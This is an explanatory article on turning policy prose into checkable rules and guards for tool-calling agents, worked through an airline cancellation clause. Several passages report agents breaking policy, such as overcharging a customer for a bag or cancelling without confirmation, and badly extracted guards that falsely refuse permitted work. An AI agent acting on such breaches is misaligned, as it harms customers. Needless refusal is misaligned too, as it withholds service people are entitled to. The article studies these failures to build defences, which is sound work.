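# Using language models to extract, split and verify checkable rules from policy documents

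## From policy prose to rules a program can check

Organisations use policy documents, such as company handbooks, regulations and customer-service instructions, to set out what people and software may, must or must not do. Nearly all of these documents are prose. A clerk can read and apply them, but a conventional program can enforce only rules whose conditions it can evaluate, such as "reject any booking for more than five passengers". Translating policy prose into such rules was work for specialists until 2025, when several research groups began to use language models for most of it.

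The interest comes from agents, which are language models that can call software functions, known as tools, as well as write text. A customer-service agent at an airline might have one tool that looks up a reservation and another that cancels it. A tool call is a request to run a tool, together with the values the agent fills in, such as which reservation or how many bags. Some tool calls only read data, but others change the company's records, and a mistake in those can cost somebody money.

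### The policy in the prompt

The usual way to make an agent follow a policy is to paste the whole document into its prompt, the instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The model then has to find the relevant sentences, apply them to the facts of the case and act accordingly, and nothing outside the model checks the result. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, call this the "best-effort" strategy and object that its results can differ from one run to the next, that attackers can subvert it, and that it scales badly.

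Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on the service desks of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has the policy in its prompt and tools that read and write a database. It passes a task if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 test, passed 35% of the airline tasks. In a comparison run, deleting the policy cut its score from 33% to 11%, which shows that it was using the policy. Scores have risen since. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports 60% for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on the airline tasks of the successor benchmark, τ²-bench.

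An agent can pass a task while breaking the policy. If it cancels a trip without asking the customer to confirm, for example, the database can still end up in the right state. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore counted breaches call by call, and found that 66.3% of an agent's state-changing calls on the airline tasks broke the policy. Under a more lenient reading of the confirmation requirement, the figure was 36.8%, so the interpretation of one sentence can greatly change the result. The agent ran on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models. Larger models do not always comply better, since Llama-3.3-70B, which is also older, did worse, at 86.9%. Models seem to have particular trouble with prohibitions. In *COMPASS* (2026), seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly across eight industry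 scenarios but refused only 13–40% of the adversarial requests that company policy forbade.

*Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces a conversation with such a breach. A simulated customer, flying alone in economy, asks for a second checked bag. She is a silver member, and the policy gives silver members in economy two free bags. The agent looks up her profile, which shows her membership level, but quotes her 50 dollars for the extra bag. It lists the changes, gets her "yes", and calls the baggage tool with one paid bag. The agent had all the facts it needed to apply the rule, and the customer's consent did not prevent the error because she did not know the rule.

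Cao points out that policies written for human employees work in typical cases but are ambiguous in unusual ones, where an employee could ask a supervisor and an agent cannot. In the airline policy, one sentence forbids changes to basic economy flights and another allows cabin changes on every reservation. The three models in Cao's study disagreed on whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight, and some gave different answers on repeated runs.

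Cao found 15 gaps of this kind in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The two in retail did no harm, because the retail tools contain 32 checks and lock an order once the agent has changed it. The airline tools leave much more unchecked, and the airline policy includes the warning "The API does not check" (the API is the interface through which the agent calls its tools). With only two domains to compare, Cao cannot separate the effect of the simpler policy from that of the stricter tools. Still, the retail case shows that a check inside the software can make an ambiguity harmless, provided someone has decided which reading the check should enforce.

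### A check before each tool call

A guard is a check that runs after the agent chooses a tool call and before the tool executes, and it blocks any call that would break a rule. The documentation of a released package, PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, gives a simple example in which a calculator policy forbids division by zero and the guard rejects a request to divide 5 by 0.

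The package implements ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues built at IBM Research. Its guards are ordinary Python code that can examine the call's arguments and the conversation so far, and can use read-only tools to look things up, such as whether a flight still has seats. When a guard blocks a call, the agent has to revise its plan. The language model drafts the rules and writes the code beforehand, so the check itself involves no model judgement. People can read the code, test it and correct one rule without touching the others. Yu and colleagues, whose guards work on the same principle, found that breaches on the airline tasks fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of state-changing calls.

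A guard can also be a language model. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second model reads the conversation and judges each state-changing call against the policy. This handles unexpected phrasing from customers better, and the paper criticises a rival system whose airline rules searched the conversation for fixed keywords. But when Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method, simulations took 74% longer on average. The method also makes the check depend on a model's judgement, which the guard was supposed to avoid.

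Both kinds of guard miss some failures. Zwerdling and colleagues note that a guard does not detect when the agent fails to act, for example by refusing a cancellation that the customer is entitled to. *PolicyGuide* (2026) argues that guards intervene only once the agent proposes a call, which is too late to steer the conversation that led to it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that break the policy even though every individual check passes. For example, a series of payments, each below the approval limit, can add up to far more than that limit.

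A guard that enforces a badly extracted rule can block actions the policy allows, an error called a false refusal. Yu and colleagues had a model extract rules from a policy that required the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The resulting rule blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed. A clerk would understand that the lookups had to be allowed, but a program applies the rule as written. A company that installs badly extracted rules may therefore replace policy violations with false refusals.

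### The cancellation clause

The airline policy contains a clause on cancelling reservations that is short enough to work through by hand and awkward enough to cause trouble at nearly every stage of extraction. Zwerdling and colleagues use it to explain ToolGuard. In the version that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, print in full, the agent may cancel a reservation if at least one of the following holds:

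- the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the reservation is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance, and the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

Two more conditions apply in every case: the customer must not have flown any part of the trip and must explicitly confirm the cancellation. If the customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent has to transfer the case to a human.

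The confirmation requirement comes from a different part of the document, a general rule about any action that updates the booking database. The rule's bracketed list of examples includes booking, flight changes, baggage, cabin changes and passenger details, but not cancelling. Zwerdling and colleagues apply the rule to cancellations anyway. This is surely the right reading, since a cancellation updates the database, but a model that treated the list as complete would not require confirmation for cancellations.

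The original 2024 wording is structured differently. It first lets the agent cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking or after a cancellation by the airline. An "otherwise" clause then requires economy passengers to have insurance that applies, while business passengers need nothing. The two versions permit the same cancellations, which is worth checking by hand because a model should derive the same rules from either wording.

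Each condition in the clause rests on statements that are either true or false of a particular reservation at a particular moment, such as "booked within the last 24 hours". A yes-or-no statement of this sort inside a rule is a predicate. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, add that a predicate should be observable, so that the system can actually find out whether it is true. A few small words join predicates into rules. "A and B" is true when both parts are true, "A or B" when at least one is, and "not A" when A is false. "If A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false. With these, the whole clause becomes one statement:

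> **If** the agent cancels the reservation, **then** the customer has **not** flown any part of the trip, **and** the customer has confirmed, **and** (the booking is at most 24 hours old **or** the airline cancelled the flight **or** the cabin is business **or** (the customer has insurance **and** the insurance covers the reason)).

The brackets matter, and careless handling of the "or" can turn a generous policy into a harsh one.

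The customer with the two bags booked an economy reservation on 7 May 2024, without insurance. The benchmark's policy sets the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May. Suppose her plans have changed and she wants to cancel, but the airline is still operating the flight. The first alternative is false because the booking is almost eight days old, and the other three are false too. The guard therefore blocks the call even if she has confirmed. If the reservation were in business class, one alternative would be true, and only one is needed.

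### What a finished rule looks like

A rule, in this setting, is a statement from the policy that links a condition to an action that the policy allows, requires or forbids. Extraction systems store each rule as a record with fixed fields. ToolGuard attaches every record to one tool and gives it a name, a description, references to the source, and examples of compliance and violation. For the four alternatives of the cancellation clause, a record in that format could look like this:

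| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Eligibility for cancellation |
| Description | Before the agent calls the cancellation tool, at least one of these must hold: the booking is at most 24 hours old; the airline cancelled the flight; the cabin is business; the customer has insurance that covers the reason. |
| References | The passage under "Cancel flight" that begins "Otherwise, flight can be cancelled if any of the following is true", with its four items |
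| Compliance examples | A customer cancels an economy reservation 18 hours after booking. A customer with insurance cancels a basic economy flight for a reason that the insurance covers. |
| Violation examples | A regular member without insurance tries to cancel an economy reservation 36 hours after booking. |

The references let a reviewer check each rule against the document and catch hallucinated references, where the model cites a passage that does not exist or does not support the rule. The examples here follow those of Zwerdling and colleagues. ToolGuard later uses them as software tests, rewriting a guard until it allows the compliant cases and blocks the violations, or until it runs out of attempts.

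The record that Zwerdling and colleagues print also lists a cancellation without the customer's confirmation as a violation. That case belongs under the confirmation rule, which needs its own record. The condition about flights already flown needs a separate record too. Some sentences need no record, such as the promise of refunds within 5 to 7 business days in the same part of the policy. That is a fact for the agent to pass on, and a guard has nothing to check.

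*Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) covers laws and standards as well as company rules, so its records also include fields for whom a rule binds, the harm it addresses, its exceptions and the evidence that would show compliance. These records too keep a pointer to the source passage.

A single request to a model rarely yields a clean set of records. Yu and colleagues had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules that their model extracted from the airline policy, because the rules could not have worked as written. This is the reason for using a reflection loop, in which the model drafts rules, a critic looks for faults, and the model revises, repeatedly. The critic may be the same model under different instructions, another model, or a plain program.

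Two measures of extraction quality are precision, the share of extracted items that are right, and recall, the share of the right items that the model extracted. If an expert finds ten relevant passages in a policy and the model returns eight, seven of them correct, precision is 7/8 (88%) and recall is 7/10 (70%). Zwerdling and colleagues care more about recall, arguing that a reviewer can delete a wrong item more easily than notice a missing one.

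### Where the method comes from

Programs that execute written rules are much older than language models. Datla and colleagues mention OpenFisca, a platform for expressing tax and benefit law as code; DMN, a standard for decision tables; and Open Policy Agent, an engine that evaluates rules written in its own language, Rego. All three require an expert to turn the text into logic first.

In March 2025, Chen and colleagues presented ShieldAgent, in which GPT-4o extracts logical rules from regulations and company handbooks, refines them over repeated passes and groups them by the action they constrain. ToolGuard, presented in July 2025, compiles the rules for each tool into guard code. In December 2025, Datla and colleagues released Policy-to-Tests (P2T), which converts governance documents such as the EU AI Act into structured records that other enforcement and testing software can use. ToolGuard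 has since been added to Langflow, whose *Policies (Beta)* documents it as a ready-made component for people who build agents.

The systems differ in detail, but the work falls into roughly this order:

1. Set up the loop: who drafts, who criticises, when to stop.
2. Find candidate rules, then go back for the ones the first pass missed.
3. Split compound rules into atomic ones, which nobody can divide further without changing what the policy permits.
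4. Merge duplicates and look for conflicts.
5. Set aside rules that a guard cannot decide from the information it has when it runs.
6. Check every reference against the document.
7. Test the rules and the guards.
8. Have a person review the result.

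## Setting up the loop: stages, critic and stopping rule

A reflection loop is short enough to write out in full:

```
rules  = draft(policy, tools)
faults = criticise(rules, policy)
passes = 0
while faults remain and passes < limit:
    rules  = revise(rules, faults)
    faults = criticise(rules, policy)
    passes = passes + 1
give the rules and any remaining faults to a reviewer
```

For the insurance item in the cancellation clause, a first draft might allow the agent to cancel "if the customer has travel insurance". The critic compares this with the policy and flags that the insurance must also cover the reason for cancelling. The model adds the condition, the critic finds nothing else, and the loop ends after one revision.

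The outline leaves the developer three choices: whether to use one long prompt for everything or a separate stage for each kind of fault, which critic to use, and when to end the loop. A bad choice can make the rules worse, because a loop with a poor critic replaces correct rules with wrong ones.

### One long prompt or separate stages

For ToolGuard, Zwerdling and colleagues chose separate stages, each with its own detailed prompt and worked examples. The stages run in this order:

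1. Create: the model drafts a record for each rule that applies to a tool.
2. Add: the model goes back to the document for rules it missed.
3. Split and merge: the model breaks compound rules into atomic ones, especially where "or" joins the conditions, and then removes duplicates.
4. Review: the model asks whether a guard could decide each rule from the tool's arguments, the conversation and earlier tool calls. Rules that fail go into an archive with an explanation.
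5. Correct references: the model rechecks the cited passages of the rules that passed the review.
6. Create examples: the model writes cases of compliance and violation.
7. Add examples: the model looks for situations that the examples do not cover.
8. Human review, which is optional: an expert edits, adds or deletes rules and examples.

This order saves some work. Merging comes right after splitting because splitting tends to produce duplicates. The model corrects references only after the review, so it skips rules that have already been archived.

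Zwerdling and colleagues did not test these stages against a single long prompt, so the case for them rests on design arguments. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), which extracts condition–action rules from instructional documents, uses five phases, each aimed at one way that extraction fails: missed content, bundled obligations, rules nobody can judge or carry out, duplicates and conflicts, and rules without support in the source. A model runs the first four phases and a program runs the fifth. Some of these tasks also conflict, because the model should include anything that might be a rule when looking for missed ones, but discard candidates when merging and reviewing. With a single prompt, the model has to balance the two itself. Separate stages also leave a record after each step, so a developer can find out which one lost a rule.

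Working in stages takes more model calls and creates more chances to damage a rule that was already right. The calls are cheap. Datla and colleagues' P2T pipeline, which also works in stages, processed four governance documents for about $20 in total, taking between half an hour and three hours per document.

The released ToolGuard package does not follow the published order exactly. Its documentation, *AI Agents Policy Adherence*, lists six steps for version 0.2.17:

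| Job | Zwerdling and colleagues | Package, version 0.2.17 | *Beyond Similarity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find rules | Create | Create | Phase 1 |
| Look for missed rules | Add | Add, three passes by default | Phase 5 reports uncovered text |
| Split compound rules | Split and merge | No separate step | Phase 2 |
| Merge duplicates | Split and merge | No separate step | Phase 4 |
| Check that a guard can enforce the rule | Review | Review; feasibility | Phase 3 |
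| Check references | Correct references | Correct references | Phase 5 |
| Make each description complete in itself | No separate step | Self-contained | No separate step |
| Write examples | Create and add examples | A setting controls the number | No separate step |

Splitting and merging may now happen inside the package's other steps, but the documentation does not mention either, so users should check the output for compound and duplicate rules. Developers can also switch steps off. To save time, the documentation's calculator example runs only the "create" step, which produces a single draft with no loop.

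### ShieldAgent's queue of vague rules

ToolGuard's stages pass over every rule. Chen and colleagues designed ShieldAgent's loop for long documents such as the GitLab company handbook, where checking everything may cost too much, so it starts with the rules most likely to need work. Their Algorithm 2 runs as follows:

1. Give every rule a vagueness score and put the rules in a queue, vaguest first.
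2. Take the first rule and ask the model whether it is verifiable, meaning that the agent's observations and past actions can settle its predicates. If it is, the rule leaves the queue. If not, the model rewrites it, and the new version goes back into the queue with a new score. Each rewrite uses up part of a fixed budget.
3. When the queue is empty or the budget has run out, group predicates with similar meanings and ask the model to merge those that say the same thing. Rules that a merge has altered go back into the queue.
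4. If a whole round has changed nothing, stop. Otherwise start another round, up to a set maximum.

The score comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Multiplying two such lists together gives a similarity, which is 1 for identical texts and lower for unrelated ones. A predicate's vagueness is its average similarity to the *k* predicates most like it, and a rule is as vague as its worst predicate:

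$$V(p_i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k} s_{i,m} \qquad\qquad V(r) = \max_{p \in r} V(p)$$

Here $s_{i,m}$ is the *m*-th highest similarity between predicate $p_i$ and the other predicates of the same type. The algorithm compares actions only with actions, and situation descriptions only with situation descriptions.

Here is how four predicates from the cancellation clause would score with *k* = 2, using invented similarities:

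| Predicate | 24 hours | Business | Has insurance | Covers reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked within 24 hours | – | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | (0.40 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.375 |
| Cabin is business | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.300 |
| Customer has insurance | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | 0.80 | (0.80 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.575 |
| Insurance covers the reason | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | – | (0.80 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.600 |

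A rule about business class would score 0.300 and one about the 24-hour window 0.375. The insurance rule contains the last two predicates and takes the higher of their scores, 0.600, so the model looks at it first. (Cancelling is a predicate too, but all three rules share it, so the example leaves it out.)

The order is sensible here because whether insurance covers a reason is the hardest of the four questions. But the scoring method is doubtful. Chen and colleagues observed that concrete rules usually have specialised predicates that differ from one another, and the formula measures only how much predicates differ. "Customer has insurance" scores 0.575 because it closely resembles another predicate, although a database lookup settles it quickly. A vague predicate such as "the request is reasonable" could score low if nothing else in the policy resembled it.

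This does limited damage while the budget lasts, because the score only sets the order and the model's own check decides what to rewrite. Once the budget runs out, the rules left in the queue go unchecked. The stopping test does not catch this, because a round without merges then counts as a round without changes, and the algorithm stops as if it had finished. An implementation should report the unchecked rules separately.

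Chen and colleagues tracked the loop's progress on the GitLab handbook by having GPT-4o rate how vague the rules were after each round. GPT-4o had also rewritten the rules, so it was rating its own output.

### Does a model improve its own draft?

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recount in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that researchers have argued since 2023 about whether language models can correct their own output. That year Madaan and colleagues presented Self-Refine, in which one model repeatedly criticises and revises its own output, and reported improvements. Later in 2023 Huang and colleagues responded with a paper titled in part "cannot self-correct reasoning yet", which showed that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Critics also pointed out that some of the reported gains depended on experimenters using the correct answers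 to stop the loop once the model was right, so that revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Recent experiments explain much of the disagreement. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) asked 29 open-weight models to revise their answers with no new evidence. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Averages hid many changes in both directions. On the reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones.

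A simple identity shows when this trade pays off. Let *A* be the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1 - A)\,R - A\,H$$

Suppose a critic repairs 35% of the bad rules and spoils 5% of the good ones. If 60 of 100 drafted rules are right, it repairs 14 and spoils 3 on average, so the set improves. If 90 are right, it repairs 3.5 and spoils 4.5, so the set gets worse. As first drafts improve, the critic has to spoil a smaller share of the good rules for the loop to help. A loop that helped a 2024 model may therefore make a stronger model's rules worse, unless the stronger model is also a better critic.

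The wording of the critic's instructions affects how many right answers it spoils and how many wrong ones it repairs. Zhang tried five versions on the reading questions with 11 models, and all five lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request did the least harm, while pushing the model to change its answer spoiled more right answers than it repaired wrong ones. A prompt that says "find the errors in these rules" is probably a bad idea too, because it implies that there are some. In contrast, when OLMo-3-7B had to choose between keeping and changing each mathematics answer, it kept practically all of them and its score did not change.

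Stav and colleagues tested self-correction in five models on several kinds of task and found the most consistent gains where answers are easy to verify. Their clearest case was a logic puzzle in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors and turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On harder general questions, it turned up to 13% from right to wrong. In a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

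Rule extraction raises both kinds of question. It is easy to check against the text whether a draft includes all four alternatives of the cancellation clause. But deciding whether the confirmation requirement covers cancellations takes interpretation, because its list of examples omits them, and a model that rereads the passage may just swap one reading for another.

The most direct evidence on policy documents comes from Datla and colleagues. In P2T, a model acting as judge looks for faults such as an empty scope, evidence that nobody could verify, or a requirement that conflicts with its own exceptions. A second model then repairs what the judge flags, with as few edits as possible. Datla and colleagues ran the extraction with and without this step and compared the results with rules that human annotators had written:

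| Model | Measure | Draft only | With judge and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Coverage | 0.930 | 0.944 |
| | Span F1 | 0.971 | 0.978 |
| | Similarity of requirements | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Coverage | 0.888 | 0.803 |
| | Span F1 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| | Similarity of requirements | 0.395 | 0.269 |

Coverage is the share of the annotators' passages for which the model produced at least one rule. Span F1 combines precision and recall in finding the right passages. The last measure compares what each rule requires with the annotators' version.

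The repair step slightly improved every measure in the table with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, an older model from 2024, the repaired set covered fewer passages and its requirements moved further from the human versions. Its F1 still rose, presumably because the repair step removed rules based on the wrong passages. Datla and colleagues write that coverage improved with both models, but in their own figures it fell with GPT-4o-mini. If a missing rule is worse than a superfluous one, as Zwerdling and colleagues believe, the step made GPT-4o-mini's output worse.

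None of these differences is large. The coverage figures match whole numbers of passages out of 71, the size of the annotated set for Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, one of the four documents. If that was the test set, GPT-5-mini covered one more passage and GPT-4o-mini covered six fewer.

### Critics with outside evidence

A model that rereads its own draft can use only the policy and the same abilities that produced the draft, so if it misread "otherwise" the first time, it may well misread it again. A program can supply facts that do not depend on how anyone interprets the policy. A text search shows whether a quoted sentence occurs in the document. A type checker, which tests whether code uses data that exists and has the right form, finds a guard that refers to a field the reservation database lacks. A solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, can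 show that two rules can never both hold.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) compared the two kinds of critic on rule sets with planted faults. Programs that analysed the rules found every structural fault, however large the set. Language models reviewing code and prompts with 64 rules found an unreachable rule, one that can never apply, in only two or three cases out of ten.

The wording of the program's error messages also matters. In the same work, a model repaired a faulty rule on the first attempt in 5 of 10 runs when the error message was `expected ";"`, and in all 10 when the message included the fix. Over a larger set of drafts for 12 policies, clearer messages raised successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. Rewriting error messages looks like one of the easiest improvements available.

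Outside checks also make a large difference in a similar task, translating mathematics into formal language. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) reports that a model's translations kept the meaning of the original problem in 65% of cases on one benchmark when it could use a syntax checker and a consistency check, and in 24% when it could use neither. The researchers had trained that model to use the tools, so an ordinary model might gain less.

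Correct feedback helps only if the model can act on it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing tasks with requirements a program can check, such as an exact word count. After every draft the program listed everything that was still wrong, and each model had eight revisions. Success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were at the top with 99% or more, but among lower-scoring models, size did not reliably predict success. Llama 3.1 8B reached 76%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B reached only 56%. Fixing a rule is a different task from hitting a word count, so a developer should test the chosen model on a few faulty rules before trusting it with the revisions.

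#### Two critics for Cedar policies

Programs cannot tell whether a rule means what the policy means. A guard that allows cancellation for every insured customer has no syntax errors and contradicts nothing. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, therefore combine a program with a model. Their system writes rules in Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what. A program first derives a schema from the agent's tool descriptions, that is, a list of the actions and data fields that exist. Gemini 3 Pro then drafts the rules, and two critics examine them:

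- The "hard" critic is Cedar's own checking software. It looks for syntax errors, fields that are not in the schema, conflicting rules, and rules that have no effect. Its error messages go back to Gemini 3 Pro, which gets up to three retries.
- The "soft" critic consists of two calls to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one to judge the rules against a written rubric and one to verify that judgement. It asks whether the rules match the intent of the original text.

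The paper gives two versions of the loop's stopping condition. In one, the rules must pass both critics. In the other, they only have to reach a quality threshold at the hard critic, which would let the generous insurance rule through.

Mondl and colleagues tested the system on a synthetic policy for agents that handle medical records. It covered more of the policy's 88 rules than the 23 that earlier researchers had hand-coded. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs through the Cedar rules. On ordinary, harmless tasks where the hand-coded guards were already in place, the agent had tried to write to a record in 86 runs, and Cedar blocked 85 of them. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate who the patient is before writing and to get confirmation. The agents may really have skipped both steps, but the evaluation didn't check whether each block was right,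 so we can't distinguish good coverage from false refusals. The evaluation also doesn't show how much either critic contributed.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has the model critic describe in plain language what the formal rule does, without seeing the passage it came from, and then compare that description with the original requirement. For the faulty insurance rule, the critic would write something like "any customer with insurance may cancel", and the missing condition would be easy to notice. A critic that sees the policy first can too easily read the missing condition into the rule.

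#### Proof and its limits in VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use the strictest critic of all, a program that proves things about code. From a request in ordinary language, a model writes a guard as a Python function and, separately, a list of constraints that the function must satisfy. Three checks follow. First, a model looks for ambiguities and puts questions to the user, or picks the most plausible answers itself if no user is available. Next, the system generates tests and revises the code until it passes them or runs out of attempts. Finally, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

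$$\{\text{precondition}\}\; \text{code} \;\{\text{postcondition}\}$$

The verifier tries to prove that if the precondition is true before the code runs, the postcondition will be true afterwards. For the cancellation guard, the precondition might be that the reservation record is complete, and the postcondition that the guard never returns "allow" if the customer has already flown part of the trip. A proof covers every possible reservation, while tests cover only a handful. When the proof fails, the verifier can return a counterexample, such as a business-class reservation with one flight already used that the guard would let through. This gives the model a specific case to fix, found without relying on a model's judgement.

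The proof shows only that the guard meets the constraints, which a model also wrote. If the constraints leave out the customer's confirmation, Nagini will still verify a guard that doesn't require it. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users must check the constraints by hand.

The paper's experiments do not show how much the proofs add. On a benchmark of attacks against agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time without a guard and about 10% of the time with the first draft of the guard code. The success rate fell to zero before formal verification was applied, so verification could not lower it further. A plain language model acting as guard also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer legitimate tasks (40% against 63%). A harder benchmark might show a benefit from proofs.

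### When to stop

When the critic is a program, the obvious rule is to stop when all checks pass or the loop reaches a set number of attempts. ToolGuard does this for its guard code, using a type checker and tests. Deciding when to stop is harder with a model as critic, because it can always produce another criticism, or produce none while faults remain.

ShieldAgent uses a simple stopping rule, which ends the loop when nothing changes. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated self-correction without outside feedback settles into a stable state as the model becomes less uncertain. If rule extraction behaves the same way, a lack of changes shows only that the model has become less uncertain about the extracted rules, which may still be wrong.

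Stopping at a threshold on a quality measure has a similar weakness. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a small model rewrites ambiguous rules and a larger one applies them to test scenarios. The loop ends when the average entropy of the larger model's judgements, a measure of their uncertainty, falls by less than 0.01 in a round. This is a good test of whether a rule is clear, but a rule that is clear and wrong would also pass.

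Most systems also limit the number of rounds. The limit is three "add" passes in the ToolGuard package, three retries for Cedar, and ten rounds in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), which translates ordinary language into formulas about events over time. A higher limit is not always better, since *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy beyond some point.

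Jiang and colleagues found that repeated drafts are a more useful warning sign. Failed runs often produced a draft identical, character for character, to an earlier one, and runs that had repeated a draft were much less likely to succeed later. Deleting the earlier conversation helped some models stop repeating themselves but did not reliably improve the final result. A program can detect a repeated draft with a simple text comparison, and it makes sense to end the loop there and bring in a different model or a person.

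Limiting what each pass may change also helps. *Feedback Makes Perfect* notes that a model which regenerates a whole formula to fix one part can break parts that were already correct. A loop over policy rules can avoid this by sending back only the faulty rule, as P2T does with its minimal edits, and by keeping the old version until the new one has passed the same checks. For the cancellation clause, a complaint about the insurance condition should leave the 24-hour rule unchanged. If the complaint is still open when the loop reaches its limit, the reviewer should receive the complaint, the rule and the attempted fixes.

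## Finding candidate rules and going back for the missed ones

The first pass extracts a list of candidate rules from the document. Later stages mostly split, merge, correct or reject these candidates, so the model must search the document again to recover any rules it missed.

### What the first prompt asks for

ShieldAgent's prompt, which Chen and colleagues print in full, tells GPT-4o to read the policy section by section and extract every statement that is concrete and explicitly constrains behaviour. The model fills in four fields for each one:

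| Field | What it holds | For the cancellation clause |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The meaning of any term a reader needs | Which reasons the insurance covers |
| Scope | When and to whom the policy applies | Requests to cancel an existing reservation |
| Policy description | The restriction or guideline, word for word | The sentence that introduces the four alternatives, and the alternatives themselves |
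| Reference | Every source passage the record draws on | The section "Cancel flight", and wherever the policy lists the covered reasons |

The model has to copy the wording exactly. If the definition or scope is unclear, it enters "None" instead of guessing. A second prompt then translates each record into logic.

Exact copying matters because the second prompt works from the record, not the document. In the 2024 airline wording, the sentence about insurance begins with "Otherwise", which links it to the previous sentence, about the first 24 hours. If the model paraphrases it as "economy passengers need insurance to cancel", the 24-hour exception is lost before the rule is written as logic. An exact quotation also lets a program find the passage in the document later.

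But a copied sentence may make no sense by itself, as in the "Otherwise" example. The definition and scope fields are meant to supply what the sentence lacks, so that a reader can interpret each record alone. Another 2026 system, also called *PolicyGuard*, reviews documents rather than tool calls. It solves the same problem by storing each piece of policy text with the surrounding material needed to understand it.

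A model can still fill in the fields badly. Chen and colleagues show a record for a GitLab handbook rule that forbids users to access, modify, delete or disseminate confidential information without authorisation. The record defines "confidential information" as unauthorised access to protected data, or its modification or dissemination, which describes the offence rather than the information. The logical rule printed beside the record covers only deletion, so the other three acts would need their own rules.

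The first prompt in *Beyond Similarity* gives a fuller list of what to extract: requirements, prohibitions, permissions, exceptions, and weak recommendations signalled by words such as "prefer" or "normally". Including permissions is important for guards because the cancellation clause is a permission. It lists the cases in which the agent may cancel, and the guard blocks the rest. The prompt excludes background, and also excludes definitions unless a rule depends on them. It tells the model to extract "conservatively", although the stated aim of this phase is to miss as little as possible. Anyone who borrows the prompt should probably delete that word.

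### One tool at a time or the whole document

ShieldAgent extracts rules from the whole document and then groups them by action. ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, starts from the tools. It prompts the model to identify which parts of the policy apply to each tool in turn, and the model has access to the tool descriptions and specifications.

The confirmation requirement shows why this can help, because its list of examples omits cancelling. A model searching for rules about the cancellation tool has a reason to check whether the requirement covers it. A model working through the document from top to bottom has to decide which tools each passage governs, and models make mistakes at this step. When Yu and colleagues extracted rules clause by clause, some candidates required confirmation for tools that only look things up or calculate, so a customer would have had to approve a flight status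 check. Another 11 of their 79 airline candidates applied to every tool and could not be narrowed down. A stronger model also made such mistakes, with six of its 91 candidates relying on an argument that the tool does not take.

Working tool by tool means reading the airline's policy 14 times, once per tool, and extracting a general requirement such as confirmation again for every tool that changes a booking. It also misses rules that don't belong to any tool, such as the ShieldAgent rule that information sent to the user must be consistent with its source. Zwerdling and colleagues leave such rules out deliberately because they want only rules that a guard can check before a tool call. A company that wants an inventory of its whole policy also needs a pass over the whole document.

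### Where to cut the text

Long documents have to be cut into pieces, and the cuts determine which qualifiers the model sees next to a rule. Datla and colleagues tried three methods for P2T:

- **Single sentences** kept duplicates to a minimum, but the rules came out incomplete when a sentence depended on a qualifier nearby.
- **Sliding windows** show the model each sentence together with its neighbours. The rules were reasonable, but the windows overlap, so the model often restated the same rule.
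- **Paragraphs** worked best and became the default, with section headings and citations kept alongside.

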